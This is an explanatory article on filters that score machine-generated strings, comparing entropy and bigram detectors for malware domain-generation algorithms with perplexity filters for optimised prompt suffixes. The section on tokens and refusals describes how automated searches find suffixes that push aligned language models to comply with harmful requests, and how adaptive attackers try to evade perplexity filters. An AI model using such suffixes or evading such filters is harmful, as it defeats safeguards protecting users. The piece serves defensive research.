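# Entropy and perplexity filters for machine-generated strings: from malware domain names to adversarial prompt suffixes

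## Generated domain names, optimised prompt suffixes and the filters that look for them

A domain generation algorithm (DGA) is code in malware that computes large numbers of internet domain names. The attacker registers a few of them and uses those to reach infected machines. An optimised suffix is text, found by an automated search, that an attacker appends to a request so that an AI language model answers when it would otherwise refuse. DGAs became widely known in 2008 and optimised suffixes in 2023, and the people who defend against them mostly work in different fields. But machines generate both kinds of string, and the strings often look machine-generated. A typical generated domain name is qsqzphbn.biz, and a typical optimised suffix is just as hard to read. Defenders in both fields have therefore built filters that score a string by how random or improbable it looks and flag it if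 the score is too high.

### How malware finds its controller

Computers on the internet reach each other by numerical addresses, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates the names people use into those addresses. To open a website, a program sends the site's name to a DNS server. If somebody has registered the name and attached an address to it, the server returns the address and the program connects. Otherwise, the server returns an error called NXDOMAIN, for "non-existent domain". Whoever runs the DNS server, usually a company or an internet provider, can see every name that machines on the network look up, so the server is a natural place for a filter.

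An attacker who controls thousands of infected machines (a botnet) normally sends them instructions through a command-and-control server that the machines contact. The simplest design writes that server's address or domain name into the malware. Curtin, Gardner and colleagues (2018) point out in *Detecting DGA domains with recurrent neural networks and side information* that this fails easily, because defenders can block a known address and seize a known name. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review written for the US Department of Homeland Security, botnets of the time spread the risk over a few dozen fixed domains, and defenders learned to block those too.

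A DGA removes the need for a fixed meeting point. The malware and its author hold the same algorithm and the same starting value, the seed, so both can compute the same list of names without communicating. The author registers one or two of these names. Each infected machine looks up the names one after another, gets NXDOMAIN for nearly all of them, and connects when a lookup succeeds. If it reaches the wrong server, it goes on to the next name. The seed is often the current date, which gives a new list every day. Curtin and colleagues also list other kinds of seed, including numbers that the author builds into one batch of the malware, and public documents such as the US Declaration of Independence. A defender who wants to cut the connection has to deal with the whole list, while the author needs to register only one name.

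### Conficker

The best-documented early case is Conficker, a worm that began spreading through unpatched Windows computers in November 2008. *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) examines its first two versions. The first version generates 250 domain names a day. For each name, it uses a random number generator seeded with the date to draw between 5 and 11 lower-case letters, each of the 26 with practically the same chance, and adds one of five endings such as .com or .info. It rebuilds the list every three hours, but because the seed is the date, every infected machine gets the same 250 names all day. Microsoft's *Conficker Domain Information* (2009), a notice for administrators searching their logs, gives ykjzaluthux.net as an example from the first version. The name qsqzphbn.biz comes from the second.

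Anyone who recovers the algorithm can compute tomorrow's list of domain names. Security firms did this for Conficker. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a chronology for ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, describes how researchers and registries then bought or blocked the names in advance and pointed some of them at their own servers to count the infected machines that connected. They could not take over the botnet this way because Conficker's authors had anticipated it. Porras and colleagues found that the worm runs a downloaded file only if the file carries a digital signature made with the authors' private key.

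The malware's authors responded in February 2009 with a version that generated more than 50,000 names a day across 110 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .cn), up from 250 names and at most eight endings in earlier versions. Piscitello concludes that blocking names in advance does not scale, because attackers can expand the list with a few lines of code, while defenders need agreements with dozens more registries to keep up. Even so, the Rendon Group credits the defenders with blocking most of what they set out to block, although nearly a million machines had already moved to the new version.

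The larger list also made it harder for the attackers to reach their own machines. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009), which uses another name for Conficker, found that each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, once a day. One registered name would thus reach about 1% of the botnet on a given day. A patient attacker would still need very few names to get through. Symantec estimated that registering one new name every day would reach a third of the machines within a month. Treating each day's 1% as an independent draw gives 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

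### From lists of names to the look of a name

DGAs have multiplied since. *A Comprehensive Measurement Study of Domain Generating Malware* (Plohmann, Yakdan and colleagues, 2016) analysed 43 families and variants and checked the registration status of over 18 million names. *DRIFT* (Lee, Jung and Jeong, 2026) assembled 148 families and about 149 million distinct names for 2017 to 2025.

A defender who knows the algorithm and the seed can compute future domain names instead of judging names by how they look. Plohmann and colleagues did this and could reliably identify the malware family from the names. It is harder when nobody has reverse-engineered the family yet or nobody can predict its seed, because the defender then has to work from traces.

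Failed lookups are one such trace, because few uninfected machines ask for hundreds of names that do not exist. *Detecting and Tracking the Rise of DGA-Based Malware* (Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, 2012) describes Pleiades, a system that finds newly infected machines by looking for clusters of these failed lookups (NXDOMAIN answers). They are a strong signal, but some attackers now avoid producing them by keeping the algorithm off the infected machines and registering every name they intend to use.

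The other trace is the spelling. Normal names contain words, abbreviations and brand names, so their letters follow the habits of some human language, while Conficker's do not. *Detecting algorithmically generated malicious domain names* (Yadav, Kumar Reddy and colleagues, 2010) compares the frequencies of characters and character pairs in generated and normal names. The method picked out Conficker's traffic at an internet provider with few false alarms. It pooled all the names that pointed to the same set of addresses, which gave it much more text to measure than the perhaps ten letters available to a filter that has to decide on a single lookup.

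### Tokens, refusals and the optimised suffix

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₙ, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) of coming next. A chatbot picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The reply therefore depends on every token in the prompt, including tokens that mean nothing to a human reader. A defender can use the same probabilities to measure how unexpected a prompt is. Most filters for optimised suffixes rely on perplexity, a score that summarises these probabilities in one number.

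A language model trained on internet text can produce a good deal of harmful material. Developers train it further, a step called fine-tuning, to refuse certain requests, typically with a short apology. This makes refusal the likely continuation of a harmful request but doesn't remove the underlying ability, so anything that shifts the probabilities back could lead the model to produce harmful material again.

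People had been writing jailbreaks by hand for some time, mostly as elaborate scenarios that mislead a model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead used a computer search to find a suffix. The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds the suffix after it. If the attack works, the model starts to comply instead of refusing, and usually continues.

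With suffixes from the search, Zou and colleagues got the open model Vicuna to produce 99 out of 100 harmful behaviours in their test set. A single suffix could work for many different requests. Suffixes also worked on commercial models that had not been used in the search, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, though only 2.1% on Claude. These models all date from 2023, so the percentages don't show how current models would fare.

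The suffix in these attacks is short. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested defences against suffixes of 20 tokens and observed that a search without further constraints typically ends in gibberish. The search looks for tokens that change the model's answer, and readability does not help with that. The attacker also doesn't need the suffix to look natural, because no person reads the prompt before it reaches the model. Similarly, Conficker's domain names didn't need to be pronounceable, because a DNS server looks up an unpronounceable name the same way as any other.

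### Scores, thresholds and errors

These filters compute a score from a string and flag the string if the score exceeds a threshold, which somebody has to choose. For domain names the score may be the entropy, a measure of how evenly distributed a string's characters are; for prompts it is usually the perplexity. Defenders still use this design. Y-Security's *DET0419 Detection Strategy for Dynamic Resolution using Domain Generation Algorithms* (2025), a set of instructions for monitoring Windows networks, combines failed lookups with a randomness score and lists "EntropyThreshold" as a setting for each user to adjust.

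Two rates describe how well a filter performs. The detection rate is the share of generated or hostile strings that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal strings that it flags. If a filter flags 900 of 1,000 generated names and 500 of 50,000 normal ones, its detection rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 1%. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, and a filter that flags every string has a detection rate of 100%, so a detection rate is of little use without the false alarm rate. The perplexity filters that Jain and colleagues tried caught at least 99% of the prompts with an optimised suffix on each of five models. Averaged over the models, they also flagged between 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, which the researchers considered far too many for a service that rejects whatever the filter flags.

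A detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate apply only to the kind of strings used to measure them. Lee and colleagues trained three existing DGA detectors on names from one year and tested them on names from later years. As the gap widened, the detectors missed more generated names because malware authors had changed their algorithms. False alarms also rose because legitimate businesses were choosing different kinds of names.

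Some of that change is deliberate. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the input with knowledge of the filter it has to pass. Testing a filter on attacks that predate it shows only how it performs against attackers who have not reacted to it, so Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the perplexity score. In the domain-name field, attackers reacted long ago with wordlist-based DGAs, which join dictionary words instead of drawing random letters. MITRE ATT&CK's *Dynamic Resolution*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, gives istgmxdejdnxuyla.ru as an example of the letter-by-letter kind, while Curtin and colleagues give dutykind.net as an example that is hard to tell from a normal name. Lee and colleagues count 15 word-based families among their 148.

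### Two questions about prompt suffixes

Defenders developed statistics for detecting generated domain names that take little compute and need no language model. Would these statistics also flag optimised suffixes? Wordlist-based generators exposed a weakness in the domain filters. Do perplexity filters have the same weakness when a suffix resembles ordinary language?

Despite their resemblance, generated domain names and optimised prompt suffixes differ in ways that affect filtering. A Conficker name is random throughout, whereas an optimised suffix follows a readable request, so a score for the whole prompt mixes the two. Conficker names also use only 26 letters, while suffixes draw on a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, many of them ordinary words.

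For the second question, the more important difference is probably what the string has to do. A generated domain name only has to be available for registration, so nearly any string will work, and the malware's author can switch from random letters to dictionary words with almost no loss. A suffix has to change the behaviour of a particular model, which most strings don't do. How far perplexity filters share the weakness of the domain filters depends largely on how much less effective a suffix becomes when the attacker also makes it readable.

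## What the entropy of a single string measures

To score a domain name's randomness with the least computation, a filter counts how often each character occurs and computes the entropy of those counts. It needs no dictionary, list of normal names or training, so a DNS server can run it on every lookup.

### The formula, worked on two names

In 1948 Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced entropy as a measure of how uncertain the next symbol from a source is. If the source produces the symbol c with probability p(c), its entropy in bits is

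H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

with the sum running over all possible symbols. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A source that draws evenly from 26 letters has log₂ 26, or 4.70 bits per letter.

A filter that scores a single domain name doesn't have the source's probabilities, so it estimates them from the character frequencies in the name. A character that occurs k times in a string of n characters is assigned probability k/n. The single-string entropy is the entropy calculated from these estimates.

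Two generated names from Curtin and colleagues make a good test. Conficker produced xobxceagb.biz from random letters, and another malware family, suppobox, produced dutykind.net from two English words. The calculation here excludes the endings .biz and .net.

- dutykind has eight letters. The d occurs twice and contributes 2/8 × log₂(8/2) = 0.50 bits. The other six letters occur once and contribute 1/8 × log₂ 8 = 0.375 bits each. The total is 2.75 bits.
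- xobxceagb has nine letters. The x and the b occur twice and contribute 2/9 × log₂(9/2) ≈ 0.48 bits each. The other five contribute 1/9 × log₂ 9 ≈ 0.35 bits each. The total is 2.73 bits.

The name made of words scores slightly higher than the random one. Any threshold low enough to flag xobxceagb would flag dutykind too.

### Length and repetition

The same formula can take another form, which makes it easier to see what goes into the score:

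H = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ k log₂ k

The first term depends only on the length of the string. The second subtracts for repeated characters, since a character that occurs once adds 1 × log₂ 1 = 0 to the sum. The score therefore depends only on the string's length and how many times each character occurs. For dutykind, it is 3 − 2/8 = 2.75, as before.

A string of n characters can score at most log₂ n, which it reaches when no character repeats. The limit is 3 bits for eight characters and 4 bits for sixteen, so a fixed threshold can be too high for short strings to reach. DomainTools, a company that sells data on domain names, suggests that generated names often have unusually high entropy, "perhaps 3.5+". If a filter uses that threshold and leaves out the ending, no name of 11 characters or fewer can reach it, because log₂ 11 is 3.46. The filter would miss every name from the first version of Conficker,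 since none is longer than that. It would flag songneckspiritprintmetal, which Curtin and colleagues quote from the matsnu family. That name consists of five ordinary English words and scores 3.66.

The order of the characters does not affect a string's entropy. The anagrams dutykind and ytkdnuid have the same character counts, so both score 2.75 bits. Some malware generates anagrams. *Exploiting Statistical and Structural Features for the Detection of Domain Generation Algorithms* (Patsakis and Casino, 2019) lists deotntexplorer, doetntexplorer and dotentexplorer among the names of the volatilecedar family. All three rearrange the letters of "dotnetexplorer" and score 3.04 bits. The string abcdefgh scores 3 bits, the maximum for eight characters, although anyone who knows the alphabet can predict each letter from the one before.

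The score also doesn't depend on which letters a name contains. Moving every letter of dutykind, a malware name made of words, one place along the alphabet gives evuzljoe, which still scores 2.75. The brand name facebook and the random-letter Conficker name qsqzphbn get the same score, because each also has eight letters and one repeat.

These examples are typical. If a generator draws eight letters uniformly at random from the alphabet, about 30% of its names have no repeated letter and score 3 bits. About 44% have exactly one letter that occurs twice and score 2.75. The remaining quarter score less. The most common score for a random eight-letter name is therefore 2.75, the same as facebook's. An English reader would suspect qsqzphbn at once because it has no vowels, but that judgement relies on knowledge of English, which the formula does not include.

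### Why a short name is a poor sample

Shannon's entropy describes a source, and a domain name is only a small sample from one. The eight-letter names in the last example come from a source with an entropy of 4.70 bits per letter, but the entropy measured from each name averages 2.74 bits and cannot exceed 3.

Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate of entropy, because it uses observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) prove in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* that it is too low on average. They add that it becomes quite unreliable when the sample is much smaller than the number of possible symbols, as is normal for a domain name.

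Most of the shortfall comes from symbols missing from the sample. Bastos and Montalvão (2025), in *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation*, illustrate this with 1,000 draws from a source that has 1,000 possible symbols, most of them rare. 859 of the symbols never appeared. Their combined probability was less than 5%, but they accounted for most of the error. An eight-letter name always misses at least 18 of the 26 letters.

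Contreras Rodríguez, Madarro-Capó and colleagues (2021), in *Selecting an Effective Entropy Estimator for Short Sequences of Bits and Bytes*, measured the effect on random bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so the true entropy is 8 bits. The plug-in estimate averaged 2.97 bits for samples of 8 bytes, 3.94 for 16, 5.77 for 64 and 7.18 for 256. It needed about 2,000 bytes to come within 0.1 bits of the true value. The first two averages are almost exactly log₂ 8 and log₂ 16, so on strings this short the score measures little more than length.

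Better entropy estimators don't help a filter much. The oldest correction, by Miller and Madow, adds (K − 1)/2N nats to the estimate, where K is the number of possible symbols and N is the length of the sample. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.) For eight letters from an alphabet of 26, the correction is 25/16 nats, or 2.25 bits. This raises an estimate of 2.75 bits to 5.00, above the 4.70-bit maximum for 26 letters. Every eight-letter name gets the same correction, so their ranking doesn't change.

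Contreras Rodríguez and colleagues compared 18 entropy estimators and recommend one that mixes the observed frequencies with equal frequencies for all symbols. It gave an accurate estimate of 7.94 bits from samples of only 8 bytes because all byte values were in fact equally likely. On dutykind, with an alphabet of 26 letters, its formula puts all the weight on equal frequencies and returns 4.70 bits, as if the name were random. All 18 estimators use only the character counts, and facebook, dutykind and qsqzphbn have the same pattern of counts, so none of the estimators can distinguish them.

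### Forty-one malware families

A filter might still work if names built from words scored lower on average. Curtin and colleagues checked this on 41 DGA families with 1.28 million names in total. They found "no serious correlation" between a family's average entropy and whether its names are built from English-like words, although they had expected length and entropy to be informative. The table shows five of their families. The lengths and entropies include the ending, and the last column shows the measure of resemblance to English that they developed instead.

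| Family | What the names look like | Average length | Average entropy (bits) | Smashword score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matsnu | several English words | 30.5 | 3.757 | 332.6 |
| suppobox | two English words or names | 17.3 | 3.341 | 152.5 |
| ramnit | random letters | 17.3 | 3.585 | 36.0 |
| conficker | random letters | 11.8 | 3.208 | 20.0 |
| murofet | random letters and digits | 41.6 | 4.488 | 38.7 |

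The names from matsnu consist entirely of words, yet their entropy averages half a bit more than that of Conficker's random names. They are also more than twice as long, and length seems to explain most of the differences in entropy between families. Curtin and colleagues publish averages for 22 of the 41 families. Calculated from those averages, the correlation of entropy is 0.87 with length but only 0.07 with the smashword score.

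Names made of words can have lower entropy than random names of the same length. The names from suppobox and ramnit are equally long on average, but suppobox scores 0.24 bits lower. A plausible reason is that English uses a few letters very often, so strings of words repeat letters more. Two accidental repeats are enough to close this gap, because in a string of 17 characters each additional letter that occurs twice lowers the entropy by 2/17, or 0.12 bits. The gap also depends on the random generator using the whole alphabet. The family ramdo produces names such as skmaogeyiwqgeyym, and the two samples in the paper contain only 13 different letters between them. Its average is 3.393 bits, barely above suppobox, although its names are almost three characters longer.

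An obvious fix is to divide the score by its maximum, log₂ n. This gives about 76% for matsnu and 90% for Conficker, which is the order a defender would want. But it penalizes long names, because a string of 40 characters has to repeat letters even if it is random. Murofet drops to about 83%, below the 93% of beebone, a family that produces names like backdates10.com. Dividing by the maximum also doesn't correct the order of the two names from the beginning, since dutykind scores 92% and xobxceagb 86%.

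### The claim that names built from words have low entropy

Researchers in the field often assume the opposite of this finding. Patsakis and Casino write that names from wordlists "not only have a low entropy" but also look as if people had made them. *Command & Control (C2) Traffic Detection Via Algorithm Generated Domain (Dga) Classification* (2025) similarly argues that legitimate names have low entropy because they contain recognisable syllables and repeated characters, while random names have high entropy.

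Matsnu builds domain names from word lists and Conficker builds them from random letters, yet matsnu's names have higher single-string entropy. The claim that word-based names have lower entropy is therefore wrong as a general rule for single strings. It is true of the generator's entropy per character, because choosing one word from a list fixes several letters at once. The two measures are easy to confuse because both use Shannon's formula, and a defender who relies on the claim will wrongly expect a low score from matsnu.

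Some papers also use "entropy" for a third kind of score, which compares a name with an outside reference. *Malware distributions and graph structure of the Web* (2017) uses "domain name entropy" for a score that looks up each pair of adjacent letters in a table of English letter pairs. This score is much closer to a cross-entropy, the average surprise of a string under a model of normal text. *Gravity Falls* (Wong and Hastings, 2026) reports results for "Shannon entropy" but takes its character probabilities from popular domains instead of from each name. A result for "entropy" in this literature may therefore not be evidence about single-string entropy.

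### The smashword score

Curtin and colleagues wanted a number that would predict how hard a DGA family is to detect. As entropy had failed, they turned to a direct comparison with English. Their smashword score takes every sequence of three, four or five letters in a name and looks it up in a list of English words:

s(x) = (1/|N(x)|) Σ log(number of listed words that contain g)

Here N(x) is the set of such sequences in the name x, and the sum runs over those g in N(x) that occur in at least one listed word. Sequences that occur in many words add more to the sum.

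The name dutykind contains 15 sequences. Several are common in English, including "kin", "ind" and "kind", but most of those that straddle the two words, such as "utyk", match nothing. The name xobxceagb contains 18 sequences, and very few occur in English words. Those that do include "xce" in "excellent", "cea" in "ocean" and "eag" in "eager". Rearranging a name's letters changes its sequences, so the score, unlike entropy, depends on letter order.

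The published values look too large for this formula. The logarithm of a word count stays below 20 even for a list of half a million words, so an average of such logarithms cannot reach 332.6. The table probably gives the sums before the division, and sums grow with length. But length doesn't explain the ranking. Suppobox scores about four times as high as ramnit, although their names are equally long, and murofet scores roughly a ninth as much as matsnu, although its names are longer. Dividing each score by the approximate number of sequences per name gives about 4.0 for matsnu and 3.6 for suppobox, against 0.8 for Conficker and 0.3 for murofet.

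Normal names also contain English words, so a high smashword score is not a sign of malware. The score mainly identifies the families that a filter looking for random spelling will miss. Curtin and colleagues give the example of darkhope.net, which suppobox generated but which could be somebody's old personal website. They conclude that nobody can build an effective classifier for such families from single names alone.

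They therefore added registration records, such as how long ago the name was registered. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the classifier detected 95% of the names from matsnu, a family absent from its training data, compared with 70% for the next best model, which also used the records. On suppobox it did no better than a model that used only the name. Part of the gain on matsnu may reflect whether a name is registered at all, since 91.7% of the normal names in their data had a record and only 0.18% of the generated ones did. That difference would not help detect the few names the attacker actually registers.

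## Comparing domain names with a model of normal names

Single-string entropy uses no knowledge of English. A filter can add that knowledge with a reference model, a table or program that assigns each character a probability in normal text. The simplest reference model is a list of letter frequencies, which lets the filter measure how unusual a name's letters are.

### Cross-entropy and divergence

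If a letter c has probability q(c) in the reference model, its surprise is −log₂ q(c) bits. In ordinary English text about 12.7% of letters are e, which gives e a surprise of 3.0 bits. The letter q makes up about 0.1% and has a surprise of 10.0 bits. The cross-entropy of a string is the average surprise of its letters:

H(P, Q) = −Σ p(c) log₂ q(c)

Here P stands for the letter frequencies in the string and Q for those in the reference model. Single-string entropy, H(P), is the same formula with p(c) inside the logarithm, so it compares the string only with itself. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the two sets of frequencies lie apart:

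D(P‖Q) = Σ p(c) log₂ (p(c) / q(c))

Splitting the logarithm of the fraction into two terms shows how the three quantities are related:

H(P, Q) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

Suppose a binary code for English gives common letters short codewords and rare letters long ones. The cross-entropy is roughly the number of bits per letter that a string takes up in this code. The entropy is roughly the number it would take up in a code designed for that string, and the divergence is the number of extra bits per letter that the English code uses. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the string's letter frequencies match the model's exactly.

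The table applies the identity to four names from the earlier examples, using English letter frequencies as the reference model. All values are in bits per letter.

| Name | Origin | Entropy | Divergence | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| facebook | brand name | 2.75 | 1.98 | 4.73 |
| dutykind | malware, two words | 2.75 | 2.02 | 4.77 |
| xobxceagb | malware, random letters | 2.73 | 3.05 | 5.78 |
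| qsqzphbn | malware, random letters | 2.75 | 4.02 | 6.77 |

The entropies are practically equal, so nearly all the difference in cross-entropy comes from the divergence. A threshold of 5 bits would flag the two random names but pass facebook. It would also pass dutykind, whose letters are as ordinary as facebook's.

Cross-entropy also avoids the bias that makes single-string entropy useless on short names. It is an average of fixed values, one for each letter, so a short sample makes it noisy but not systematically too low. The divergence of a short name, however, is biased upward, because it equals the cross-entropy minus an entropy that is too low.

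A generator that draws the 26 letters evenly produces names with an average cross-entropy of 5.59 bits per letter, against 4.18 for English text. But scores for short names are noisy. The average over eight random letters typically differs from 5.59 by about 0.7 bits, and about one random eight-letter name in nine scores no higher than facebook. Letter frequencies also ignore order, so dutykind and its anagram ytkdnuid get the same score. A detector can reduce the noise by looking at more names at once and account for order by counting pairs of letters.

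### Judging names in groups

In 2010, Yadav and colleagues took normal domain names from a crawl of the whole IPv4 address space, the roughly four billion numerical addresses of the older internet protocol. For generated names, they used algorithms already seen in malware and others they expected to see. They then compared three ways of scoring each group of names that shared a set of addresses.

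The first method uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It computes the frequencies of single characters, or of bigrams (pairs of adjacent characters), over the whole group of domain names, then checks whether they are closer to the frequencies in normal names or in generated ones. For two distributions P and Q, D(P‖Q) usually differs from D(Q‖P), so Yadav and colleagues averaged the two.

The Jaccard index depends only on which bigrams occur in two names, not on how often. It is the number of bigrams the names share divided by the number that occur in either. The names dutykind and mankind share "ki", "in" and "nd" out of ten different bigrams, so their index is 0.3. The random name qsqzphbn shares none with mankind. A group of random names has a low average index when compared with a database of normal names because few of their bigrams occur in the database.

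The edit distance between two names is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Names that a company gives its own machines often differ very little; for example, mail1 and mail2 are one edit apart. The two Conficker names ykjzaluthux and qsqzphbn are nine edits apart, although the longer one has only eleven letters. A high average distance between the names in a group therefore suggests random generation. This method needs a database of normal names only to choose the threshold.

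All three measures could detect every generated group. The divergence did so with groups of 50 names and a false alarm rate of 15%. Edit distance needed 200 names and had a false alarm rate of 8%, and the Jaccard index needed 500 and had no false alarms. Because the group size differs for each measure, these figures don't show how much of the drop in false alarms comes from the extra names and how much from the measure.

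Testing more names together helps because it reduces random error. The typical error in average surprise is about 0.7 bits for one eight-letter name, but about 0.1 bits for fifty of them, which contain 400 letters. That is much smaller than the 1.4-bit gap between random letters and English. Bigrams need more text, because 26 letters form 676 possible pairs and the same fifty names contain only 350. Letter frequencies alone should therefore separate fifty random names from fifty English ones almost perfectly. A false alarm rate of 15% suggests that many groups of normal names don't look much like the average normal name, perhaps because they contain another language, abbreviations or serial numbers.

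Grouping has practical drawbacks too. Only registered names point to an address, so an attacker who registers one or two a day gives the defender a very small group. The detector also has to wait for names to accumulate. Woodbridge, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Domain Generation Algorithms with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, cite a later comparison in which such methods often took hours to detect malicious names. In that comparison, the divergence method caught fewer than half of the generated names at a false alarm rate of 5%, much worse than in the original tests.

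Yadav and colleagues also assumed that botnets would avoid well-formed, pronounceable words because somebody has probably already registered them. This is reasonable for single words, but a list of 1,000 words yields a million ordered pairs, most of which are probably unregistered. The suppobox family uses such pairs.

### A gibberish detector, step by step

To judge a single name, a detector needs more information from each character. The usual next step is a bigram model, often called a two-character Markov chain by programmers, which predicts each character from the one before it. A popular example is a small program by Rob Neuhaus, which had already been ported to PHP and Ruby, according to *asdfjkl*, a JavaScript version. *Gibberish train/test*, a Python package of the program, includes a description complete enough to follow.

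1. The program reads a few megabytes of English text, keeps only the 26 letters and the space, and counts how often each character follows each other character. "Rob likes" adds one to the counts for r-o, o-b, b-space and so on.
2. It divides each count by the total for the first character of the pair. Each character then has a list of 27 probabilities for what comes next.
3. For a new string, it multiplies the probabilities of all adjacent pairs and adjusts for length by taking the geometric mean. A string of n characters has n − 1 pairs.
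4. It computes this score for a few strings known to be good and a few known to be gibberish. The threshold lies halfway between the worst good string and the best bad one.

The negative base-2 logarithm of the score is the cross-entropy, or average surprise per pair in bits, and one divided by the score is the perplexity per character. Prompt filters compute perplexity over tokens, using a language model instead of the table of pairs.

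If a pair never occurred in the training text, its probability would be zero, and so would the product for any string containing it. The program avoids this by starting every count at 10. If the training text contains 5,000 q's, none of them followed by s, the pair "qs" gets a probability of 10/5,270, which is a surprise of 9 bits. A single odd pair therefore raises a name's surprise but does not by itself determine how the name is classified, so an abbreviation inside an otherwise readable name need not cause an alarm.

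In the package's examples, the program accepts "seems okay" and rejects "ytjkacvzw". It would easily reject qsqzphbn, since only two of its seven letter pairs, "sq" and "ph", are at all common in English. The only uncommon pair in dutykind is "yk", where the two words meet. Unlike the letter frequencies, the bigram model also distinguishes dutykind from its anagram, whose first three pairs are "yt", "tk" and "kd".

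The weak points are the training text and the threshold. English prose has spaces between words, which domain names lack, and names in romanised Chinese contain many letter pairs that are rare in English. A threshold set using a few hand-picked strings gives little indication of the false alarm rate on real traffic. A defender can fix part of this by training on popular domain names and choosing the threshold on a large sample of them.

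### One score among many

Most later detectors use a score like this as one input among several. Casino, Lykousas and colleagues (2020), in *Intercepting Hail Hydra*, run Neuhaus's detector on each name, on the name without its digits, and on the words that a splitting program finds in it. They add a second gibberish test based on the number of distinct characters and the share of vowels. Their other features include the name's length, its longest run of consonants, the share of its three-, four- and five-letter sequences that also occur in popular domains, and the single-string entropy.

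A random forest combines all these features. Each of its 100 decision trees sorts the name through a series of tests, such as whether it is longer than 14 characters, and the trees then vote. The most influential features were the shares of four- and five-letter sequences known from popular domains, the share of the name that consists of recognisable words, the gibberish score without digits, and the length. Entropy was not among them, but it did matter for identifying which malware family had produced a name, probably because some families always use the same length and alphabet.

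Casino and colleagues tested the detector on 105 DGA families with over 95 million names. The average F1 score was 99.5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of flagged names that are generated. Computing the features took about 1.5 milliseconds per name. Some of the detector's weakest results were on families that use dictionary words.

That average comes from an easier task than defenders face. Casino and colleagues trained a separate forest for each family and tested it on equal numbers of normal names and names from that family. In practice, the family may be unknown, and normal names vastly outnumber generated ones. They tested both conditions on three families that researchers had designed with neural networks to evade detectors. With 100 normal names for each generated one, the F1 scores fell from 97–98% to 92–95%. Forests trained without any names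 from the family being tested detected 85% of the names from two of the families and 73% from the third.

### Classifiers that read the characters themselves

Hand-made features take time to design, and malware authors can evade them. Woodbridge and colleagues replaced them with a neural network that takes the raw name as input. The network represents each character as a list of 128 numbers learned during training, and a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer processes these lists in order. The layer keeps an internal state and learns how much of it to keep, overwrite or pass on at each character, so it can pick up patterns between characters that are far apart, which a bigram model cannot. The network outputs a number between 0 (normal) and 1 (generated).

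They trained the network on the million most popular websites and about 750,000 generated names from 30 families. At a threshold that caught 90% of generated names, it raised one false alarm per 10,000 normal names. A simpler classifier that used only bigrams raised one per 550 at the same detection rate. Researchers soon tried other architectures. *The More, the Better?* (2021) compares the LSTM with a convolutional network, which detects short character patterns anywhere in the name, and with a residual network, a kind that is easier to train with many layers. All three take a single name and return a probability.

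The gibberish detector's table contains only normal text, so any string that is unusual enough gets a bad score. These classifiers instead learn to separate normal names from the generated names in their training set. This makes them much more accurate on the families in that set, but they may mistake names from a new family for normal ones.

Woodbridge and colleagues removed ten malware families from an LSTM's training data. The LSTM still caught 99% of the names from fobber and 92% from hesperbot, but none from beebone, which produces names like backdates10.com. It had caught every beebone name when the family was in the training data. A random forest with hand-made features caught every beebone name without training on the family. Woodbridge and colleagues point out that this comparison favours the forest, because the people who designed its features already knew these families.

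### How detectors age

In their largest test of how detectors age, Lee and colleagues compared their detector, DRIFT, with ten existing ones. They trained each on domain names from 2017 to 2019 and tested it on every year from 2020 to 2025 without retraining. The table shows results for five of the detectors in the first and last test years.

| Detector | Missed, 2020 | Missed, 2025 | False alarms, 2020 | False alarms, 2025 |
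|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM of Woodbridge and colleagues | 5.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 12.0% |
| Convolutional network | 6.8% | 10.2% | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| Residual network | 5.7% | 8.5% | 4.3% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 19.1% | 19.3% | 19.9% | 20.0% |
| DRIFT | 4.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 9.7% |

Every detector in the table except Llama 3, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, missed about one and a half times as many names in 2025 as in 2020 and raised roughly three times as many false alarms. Llama's error rates hardly changed over the six years, so its errors probably came from how it was set up for the task rather than its age.

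DRIFT contains two transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. One processes the name character by character, and the other processes it in larger pieces that are often whole words or syllables. Before it learns to classify, each transformer is pretrained on names without labels to fill in hidden pieces, restore names whose pieces are out of order, and detect whether a name is in its original order. To fill in a hidden piece, it must estimate how probable each candidate is in that position, so in effect it learns a reference model first. This pretraining raised the accuracy over all six test years from 94.2% to 95.3%.

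DRIFT was the most accurate of the eleven detectors, by a small margin. The LSTM from 2016 reached 94.4%, and the best rival, a residual network from 2022, reached 94.9%. Newer architectures have therefore improved accuracy on this test by about one percentage point in ten years. In 2025, the convolutional network raised fewer false alarms than DRIFT but missed more names.

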